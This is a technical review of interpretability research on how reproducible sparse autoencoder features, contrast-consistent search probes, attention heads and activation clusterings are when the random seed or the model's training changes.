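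The purpose of a clustering also determines what evidence it needs besides stability. If an engineer claims that two clusters of failures have different causes, no number of reruns can show whether that is true. A repair that removed one kind of failure and left the other would be much better evidence. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) similarly requires meaningful groups to have a convincing link to knowledge of the subject and, in most cases, to be checked against the data. If the engineer only wants a varied set of test tasks, two quite different groupings might work equally well.

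Saban aims to use the taxonomy to find a new model's weaknesses with few tests, and checks this on models left out when building the taxonomy. With 50 tasks chosen by cluster, the estimated ranking of a model's weaknesses had a correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order), compared with 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the taxonomy, because the weaknesses being ranked are the failure rates on its own clusters. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks did about as well as choosing them by cluster (0.76 against 0.74), so for this purpose the clusters mainly help when only a few tests can be run.

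## Do the features that sparse autoencoders find reappear under another random seed?

Many features reappear, but the share varies. In tests on language models, SAEs that differ only in their random seed have shared from about 30% to over 90% of their features. The share depends on dictionary size, SAE type, training length and the rule for deciding whether two features are the same.

### How to match features

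An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a sparse code *z*, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of *h*:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

In a TopK SAE, the function *σ* keeps only the *k* largest entries. In a ReLU SAE, it removes the negative entries, and training also penalises the sum of the remaining ones (the L1 penalty), which pushes more of them to zero. Training minimises

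$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the second term is the sparsity penalty. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching row of *W*_enc determines when that feature is active.

The seed sets the starting weights. Researchers compare two trained SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They usually count two columns as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This threshold is strict, because in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

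There are three common matching rules:

- **Nearest neighbour** takes the most similar feature in the other SAE, so two features can have the same match.
- **One-to-one** uses Hungarian matching to pair up all the features.
- **Strict** matches the encoders and the decoders separately. It counts a feature as shared only if both matchings select the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually give similar results, but checking the encoder can also matter. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a decoder column can point in the right direction while its feature is almost never active, because other features repeatedly rank above it and fill the top *k*.

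### The 30% result

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed. Under the strict rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

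Most pairs were either close matches or had little in common, so the low figures don't come mainly from pairs that just missed the 0.7 threshold. Adding more runs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35% of its features still had no counterpart in any of them. The trend suggested that some features would remain unmatched, at least with a modest number of further seeds.

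Features without a counterpart tended to be harder to interpret, but some were quite clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description was 86.5% accurate at predicting where the feature was active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was active on odd characters inside longer words. An analyst with only the second SAE might never learn that the studied model's activations contain a direction for these citations.

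Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and more active features per token each reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The Llama result came from a different model and a larger dictionary, so either or both could have caused the drop from 42% to 30%.

SAEs that start from the same seed can look more reproducible than they are. The developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. Other researchers had successfully matched features between layers using this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

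### Why another study reports 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They propose a score called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient), which is the average cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

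Here *A* and *A*′ are two dictionaries with *n* features each, *aᵢ* and *a′ⱼ* are their columns, and *M* is a one-to-one matching. The score ignores the sign of the cosine. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 when trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 8 of Pythia 160M.

PW-MCC is an average over matched features, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features reappeared. If half of the features match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.4, PW-MCC is 0.70, but only 50% of the features pass the 0.7 threshold. PW-MCC also leaves out the encoder, which the strict rule includes.

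The measure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. When Song and colleagues compared two TopK SAEs, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. The average was near 0.80, so the share above 0.7 was between about half and 83%, still more than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for the same language model. But Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as large, took activations from a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Their result is evidence that SAEs can be highly consistent, but Paulo and Belrose's results show that they aren't always.

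Common features also have much closer matches than rare ones, which the average doesn't show. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their match, compared with 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times per million. A rerun is therefore least likely to reproduce the features an analyst would need for studying rare behaviour.

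### Features that almost always or almost never return

Comparing two SAEs shows whether a feature reappeared once, but not how likely it is to reappear. To estimate that probability, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and received the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers picked one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

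$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\cos\bigl(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

Here *eᵢ*⁽⁰⁾ is the decoder column of feature *i* in the reference SAE, *eⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁾ is column *j* in run *k*, and *p̂ᵢ* is the reappearance probability. This probability averaged about 0.75, with most features near 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). Depending on the table, the paper reports 45% or 52% of features as stable in this setup, and 8% or 10% as unstable.

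A language model's descriptions of what activated unstable features were mostly about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Its descriptions of stable features more often involved phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only the description, GPT-5 correctly identified whether the feature was stable in 88 of 100 cases.

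Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features matter by masking them (setting their entries in the code to zero). Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers compensated by masking four unstable features for every stable one. They measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE still explained, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

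Masking unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, while masking far fewer stable ones did much more damage. Most of what the SAE contributes to both therefore comes from features that would reappear under another seed. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters a lot, but only in a rare situation, would hardly affect them.

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, so the stability in the trained model must come partly from what GPT-2 learned. Many features still received convincing descriptions, which means a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is reproducible.

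Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
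| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. However, an SAE can be more stable without reconstructing worse. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, explained as much variance as the last TopK SAE but had a third as many unstable features.

Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU SAEs had many rare features that matched poorly, which lowered the average. The two studies also used different models and settings, so it isn't clear which type is more stable in general.

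The effect of dictionary size also varies between models. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

### How a plane can return without its axes

When a feature doesn't reappear, the new SAE may not capture that part of the activations, or it may represent the same part with different directions.

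Suppose some of the activations lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions. An SAE trained with one seed has three features in the plane, which point at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another seed gives features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two features. A point at 30°, at a distance of 1 from the centre, is 1.15 times the 0° feature plus 0.58 times the 120° feature, or equally 1.15 times the 60° feature plus 0.58 times the 300° feature.

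Both SAEs reconstruct every point perfectly with at most two active features, so the training loss doesn't favour either. But each feature in one SAE is 60° from the nearest feature in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At the usual threshold, no features match, even though both sets span the same plane.

The axes would be easier to identify if the activations lay only at 0°, 120° and 240°. The first SAE would then need one feature per point and the second would need two, so an L1 penalty would favour the first. TopK training that allows two active features might still not favour either SAE, because its loss doesn't reward using only one.

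Different sets of features can represent even a single direction. Two features at 60° on either side of a direction *v* add up to exactly *v*. A second SAE can do the same with two features tilted 60° from *v* in an orthogonal dimension, and then no feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.25 with any feature in the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this similarity can be arbitrarily low even when both SAEs have zero reconstruction error.

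Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They compared the subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) that the unstable features span. The main directions from one seed captured another seed's unstable features nearly as well as that seed's own main directions did. The unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable features. The shared region therefore still has about 450–500 dimensions, far more than a plane.

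To test the explanation, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared with an average probability of about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered a similar plane from run to run.

The experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show this causes all the instability in GPT-2. The 20 features existed in the artificial data, and the researchers partly recovered them by subtracting the stable features from the activations and clustering what remained. To do this, they had to know how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real model. Still, the result shows that there can be a true feature to find even when a learned feature doesn't reappear under another seed.

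### Good reconstruction comes first

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, but reconstruction can level off long before the features become reproducible. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes SAEs trained with limited computation whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, although the similarity between their decoders was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement about when features were active lagged behind.

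Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the delay on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the average nearest-neighbour similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. The random level was therefore about 0.30. This is much higher than the 0.14 for GPT-2 because random directions lie closer together in fewer dimensions.

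Liu also found that restarting inactive features pushed the similarity to an early peak of 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. On a larger model, dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3–4.7 times the random level after enough training. Some of the instability of wide dictionaries may therefore come from stopping training too early.

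The amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to that with 500 million. But for one type of SAE, only 2% of features passed the strict rule with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

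Even these figures may overstate how well features match across different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same index number in both SAEs. With tens of thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a seed.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 9% of the known features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs were trained 200 times on data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but they matched a known feature only 215 times out of a possible 51,200. They used at least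 ten times as many active features as the data required.

This makes it risky to treat all dictionaries that reconstruct well as equally good. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between seeds and interpreted the dictionaries as "different but equally valid decompositions". That interpretation may be right, but the dictionaries could also all be poor.

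### Fifteen features instead of thousands

Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to sort the sentences in models' written reasoning into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with only 15 features on the averages.

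They then retrained this SAE with five different seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of the features (14 out of 15) matched one-to-one with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% to the small dictionary. Averaging over sentences may also have helped, since it removes much of the detail about individual words.

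The test covered one of the study's nine models and used the same layer, number of features and sentences throughout. The researchers had chosen the layer and number of features by scoring many combinations, partly on how well a language model could apply the resulting categories. Different choices would have produced a different list of reasoning types, which might have been just as stable.

Analysts can also check whether the inputs or tokens behind a feature stay together, even if the feature doesn't reappear. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a language model's unembedding matrix, the fixed table, with one row per token, that the model uses to score possible next tokens. To explain why the model scores "bug" above "insect", for example, they found the features that most favour "bug" and listed the tokens most strongly associated with them, which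 gives a group of related tokens for each word.

He and colleagues trained three such SAEs with different seeds. The third SAE recovered 72–75% of the tokens that the other two agreed on. Taking the nearest rows in the matrix, without an SAE, recovered 43–49%, and groups for unrelated words recovered less than 2%.

This is good evidence that the groups have a reproducible core. But the test is fairly lenient because it leaves out every token that only one of the first two SAEs found, and He and colleagues note that the full groups vary. Another run can also split one feature's top tokens across several features. Allowing up to three matches per feature recovered a median of 83–90% of its top tokens.

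### Making SAEs more stable

To remove unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE on two of four standard tests and slightly lower on the other two.

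This method requires training several SAEs, although a modest number was enough. It makes the dictionary more stable partly by leaving out unstable features, which is a drawback if the analyst cares about rare ones. During the further training, some of the features drifted towards directions that reappear less often across runs, which suggests that these directions are useful for reconstruction.

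**Constraining the dictionary** leaves fewer equally good solutions. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder column, which made TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B more alike across seeds throughout training. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the features a fixed order and improved consistency over a type of SAE that orders them only in groups. A constraint can also reduce accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues tried one that other researchers had developed for image models, which ties features to typical data points, but couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text.

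**Calculating better codes** can help too. An ordinary encoder computes each code in a single step, which is fast but often not optimal. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace it with a separate optimisation for every activation:

$$z=\arg\min_{z\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert h-W_{\text{dec}}z-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Choi and colleagues then recalculate the sizes of the active features without the L1 penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. Across four small language and vision models, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The improvement over the best SAE was larger, at 13.3%, when matched features were compared by how strongly they were active on the same inputs. The method takes more computation, and they haven't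 tested it on models with billions of parameters.

**Penalising redundant features** discourages an SAE from using several similar features at once. Choi and colleagues include such a penalty. Without it, the average cosine on an image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were duplicates, so a high consistency score can be misleading. Jin, Wang and colleagues use a similar penalty in *C²R* to stop SAEs from splitting one concept over several features. They report less splitting on three language models but no test with different seeds, so it isn't known whether their penalty makes features more reproducible.

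### A useful decomposition or a canonical one?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. They see feature discovery as dividing that space into useful categories, which an analyst can divide further. Song and colleagues think a canonical set, a single correct list of basic features, is still a reasonable goal, and that better methods could bring SAEs closer to it.

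Song and colleagues support this with a theorem. Two TopK SAEs must learn identical dictionaries, except for the order and scale of their features, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, different sparse codes always give different outputs, and the data contain enough combinations of features. In a small artificial example with 16 features, three active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

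The theorem offers little assurance about real models. Its proof uses a set of 940,800 examples for the small case, though 50,000 were enough in practice. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the set would contain about 10³⁶³ examples. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, and those activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions. Song and colleagues therefore treat high consistency on real models as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

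Choi and colleagues provide some support for treating consistency between seeds as a sign that an SAE has found the true features. In their artificial data, the SAEs that agreed most between seeds also tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. But these data were built as sums of a few fixed directions, and the correlation may not carry over to language models, whose activations may not have that structure.

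Better optimisation may not remove the instability. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the training objective itself can favour different features depending on which ones the SAE learned earlier. In such cases, removing the instability would require changing the objective.

About half of the features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared almost every time, and few did when the model had random weights, so the recurring features aren't arbitrary. The rest depend to varying degrees on the seed. It is reasonable to treat them as one of several possible descriptions until another run or an intervention on the model supports them.

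Perfect agreement between seeds still wouldn't establish a canonical set of features, because the features also depend on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. In one of Choi and colleagues' smaller dictionaries for an image model, a single feature responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large instead had six features for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Both dictionaries could be perfectly reproducible, so retraining with new seeds wouldn't show whether the model represents one concept or six.

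## Do groupings of activations hold when the clustering or the model's training is repeated?

Clustering the same activations repeatedly can give the same two groups every time, or either of two very different splits, depending on the run. When researchers retrain the model, some of its representations come out similar, but there is little evidence on whether the same discrete groups return.

### Searching for truth without labels

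Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a language model represents as true without using labels for which statements are true. They gave the model each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one version was true and the other false. From the activation for each "Yes" version they subtracted the average over all "Yes" versions, and they did the same for "No", so that the search wouldn't simply detect the last word.

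Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe projects an activation onto a direction *θ* and turns the result into a probability *p*. For the two versions of a question, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, the loss is

$$\bigl[p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\bigr]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

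Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods based on the difference between each question's two activations. One splits these differences at zero along the direction in which they vary most (the top principal component). The other searches for a direction along which they form two peaks. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and the simpler methods 70.1% and 70.2%. A classifier trained on the true answers reached 83.7%.

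None of these methods identifies which group is the true one. If a probe gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.1, a probe pointing the opposite way gives 0.1 and 0.9 and has the same loss. This is label switching with two groups. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the higher accuracy, which requires the true answers. They suggest that joining one statement from each group with "and" could in principle show which group is which, because the combined statement should be false and so should land in the false group.

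Accuracy calculated this way can't fall below 50%, and a useless probe may score well above that. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023), random directions scored 64% on average and CCS scored 71%.

Fry and colleagues also showed that CCS can work even if true and false texts don't form two clusters. It classifies a question by the sign of *θ*ᵀ(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻), which depends only on which version of the question lies further along the direction *θ*. CCS therefore groups questions rather than individual texts, and the activations of true and false texts can overlap heavily.

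Across 20 CCS probes trained for each case, the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.78. For GPT-Neo, a small open model, it was only 0.53, and the probes were no more accurate than random directions (55% against 56%). But a direction can recur fairly reliably without distinguishing true from false accurately. For one part of a question-answering model, the similarity was 0.84, although accuracy was only 69%, compared with 64% for random directions and 88% for a probe trained with labels.

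### The most prominent split

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and *x*⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. This is because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe with a single direction can't express every such property, so what it finds depends on the activations and the training.

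The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. They ran each method with 50 seeds on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The top principal component and k-means mostly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead of positive reviews from negative ones. CCS gave two kinds of result across runs that differed only in the probe's starting weights. In a substantial number of these runs, it separated the two words perfectly.

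A less artificial test used a description of a character called Alice, whose general views implied an opinion on texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion on those texts. Their solution differs from that of the other probes in more than its labels. Burns and colleagues had trained CCS ten times and kept only the run with the lowest loss, which would hide one of the two solutions.

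Choosing a more stable method wouldn't have helped either. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and the principal component varied less between seeds than CCS, but both picked out the irrelevant words.

The variation between seeds depends partly on the dataset. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on Llama 2 7B with 30 seeds on nine datasets. On statements about cities, it was 99% accurate with practically no variation. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its average accuracy was 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

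They found that the second term of the loss does more than prevent answers of 0.5. It also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not these matter for the contrast. Schouten and Bloem argue that the two versions should instead be opposite *relative* to how much the activations vary, which means making a ratio like this one small:

$$\frac{\sum_i\bigl(\theta^\top(x_i^++x_i^-)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl[(\theta^\top x_i^+)^2+(\theta^\top x_i^-)^2\bigr]}$$

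The ratio is 0 if the two versions always have opposite values along *θ*, and 2 if they always have the same value. Finding the best direction is an eigenproblem, a standard problem with an exact solution, so the method needs no random start. On activations at the full stop after statements about cities, the top principal component was right 51% of the time, and two variants of the new method were right 99% of the time.

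The solution also gives each candidate direction an eigenvalue, which measures how well that direction fits. Schouten and Bloem used these eigenvalues to show that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable don't isolate a single contrast. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a useful sign that a dataset may have this problem.

The exact solution doesn't remove the other difficulties. Reversing *θ* leaves the ratio unchanged, so the sign is still arbitrary. Agreement with Alice also changes between the two versions of a question, so a direction for her opinion could score as well as one for truth. And if two directions fit almost equally well, a new sample of questions could change which one fits best.

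### Retraining the model

All these tests used models that were already trained. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead retrained models from scratch and compared their attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each determine how much every token draws on earlier ones. Researchers often assign individual heads a role in a model's computation, but a retrained copy may have no head with that role.

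The study covered 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers. The researchers trained 50 models with different seeds for each configuration, except for the two largest, which had five each. For each of 100 prompts, a head produces a table of attention weights. The stability of head *i* in a reference model is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\;\overline{\cos}\bigl(A_i,\,A_j^{(n)}\bigr)$$

where *A*ᵢ is the head's table, *A*ⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the table of head *j* in the same layer of retrained model *n*, the bar denotes an average over prompts, and *N* is the number of models. Two heads may have the same best match.

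Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the deeper models.

As with matched SAE features, an average similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads reappeared, because heads that do quite different things can still score well above zero. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another looks only at the first token. The cosine similarity of their attention tables is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt, 0.42 on a 20-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may come from the measure itself.

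The measure also gives higher scores to layers whose heads are all alike, because any head there matches any other well. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers resembled their neighbours least, while early and late layers had more redundant heads. The middle layers may therefore look less stable partly because their heads are more specialised. Their lower measured stability is still a problem for anyone who wants to assign a role to a particular head.

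**Weight decay**, which shrinks a model's weights a little at each training step, improved stability. Bali and colleagues compared the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, with almost no change in how well they predicted text. This is consistent with their finding that layers with larger query weights (which help determine what a head attends to) tended to be less stable. But smaller query weights also tend to spread attention more evenly, which would make heads look more alike even if their roles didn't recur.

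**The importance of unstable heads** is less certain. Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer, but they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant on its own.

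**The residual stream**, the running sum to which every layer adds, was more stable than the heads. To compare it between models, Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA starts from a table of how similar the activations for every pair of prompts are. After centring the tables, which removes their overall averages, it takes the cosine similarity between them:

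$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

Here *K* and *L* are the two centred tables. Like a co-clustering matrix, they describe pairs of objects, so we don't need to match one model's dimensions to the other's. Different heads could plausibly add up to a similar total. But CKA and the head score measure stability on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a head score of 0.7.

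### How far the models themselves differ

Retrained models can perform alike but make different predictions. Researchers have released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten models of each size. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Training generally followed a very consistent course, although a few runs were outliers.

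*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare models' next-token probabilities. Over four phases, the models started with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, quickly diverged, and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged.

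The two results are compatible because overall performance is a much coarser measure. Two models can each answer 60% of questions correctly but share only a third of their correct answers. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions converged less reliably for rare tokens and for content words (such as nouns) than for common tokens and function words (such as "the"). Average stability on ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to stability on unusual inputs.

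### Tests that leave the important part unchanged

Repeating an analysis can reveal variation only in the steps that are repeated. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, divided about 200,000 activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, into 128 clusters and gave each cluster its own coordinates. One measure is how much these coordinates change when they are translated from cluster to cluster around a loop and back to the start. Across five seeds, the average change was between 0.545 and 0.558.

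But all five runs used the same activations and the same graph of neighbouring clusters. The result supports the claim that measurements on these 128 clusters are repeatable. It can't show whether clustering the activations again would produce the same clusters, and Javidnia acknowledges that the test doesn't reseed the whole pipeline. The paper also lists as a sign of stability that the largest connected part of the graph contained 90 clusters in every run, but this number could hardly have changed because the graph was fixed.

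A control in the same paper replaced the learned coordinates with random ones, and the average change rose from 0.554 to 1.002. The measure therefore depends on the coordinates the method learns. This control also kept the same clusters, so it provides no evidence for the clusters.

The omission matters most for comparisons between models. Each model's activations were clustered separately, so the difference between Llama's average and Qwen 2.5 3B's average of 0.690 should be compared with the variation between repeated clusterings. The difference looks very large next to the standard deviation of 0.006 between seeds, but the seed test did not repeat the clustering.

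In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) learned 256 directions along which activations change when a sentence's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. They learned these directions with five seeds on each of seven language models, starting every run on a given model from the same principal components. After Hungarian matching, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model.

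The learned directions moved far from the principal components they started from, with an average similarity to them of only 0.29 to 0.34. Ahtesham and Zhong reasonably take this as evidence that the agreement doesn't come simply from staying near the start. But runs can move far from a shared start and still reach the same local optimum because they began there, so the researchers don't claim that independent starts would find the same directions.

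A shared start should make agreement easier, so the disagreements are more informative. Even with the shared start, only 24% to 47% of the directions had a similarity above 0.9 with their match. The subspaces they span were more alike, with scores of 0.81 to 0.89. The unstable features of sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern.

In another experiment, Ahtesham and Zhong did start from random directions. On a Llama model, the result separated meaning from wording about as well as before, with a ratio of 1.86 instead of 1.88. The directions could still differ between these runs, so comparing them directly would be a useful next step.

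### Similar representations, different groups

A clustering algorithm can divide two models' activations differently even when the activations are very similar. Suppose the nearly square rectangle from earlier, with four prompts at its corners, is 1.01 wide and 1 high in one model but 1 wide and 1.01 high in another. The CKA between the models, computed with inner products, is 0.9998. But the best k-means split is left-right in the first model and top-bottom in the second, and the ARI between the two splits is −0.5.

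Such a small change wouldn't matter if the prompts formed two tight groups that were far apart. Similarity scores such as CKA don't show whether the prompts do, because these scores compare the whole arrangement of points and don't detect gaps in it.

Bali and colleagues plot heads from many models on a two-dimensional map, where heads from similar relative depths lie near each other. This suggests that a head's depth is related to what it does. The map is the closest they come to discrete groups, but it doesn't establish a fixed number of head types, because depth is a gradual scale and they coloured the map by depth instead of dividing the heads with an algorithm.

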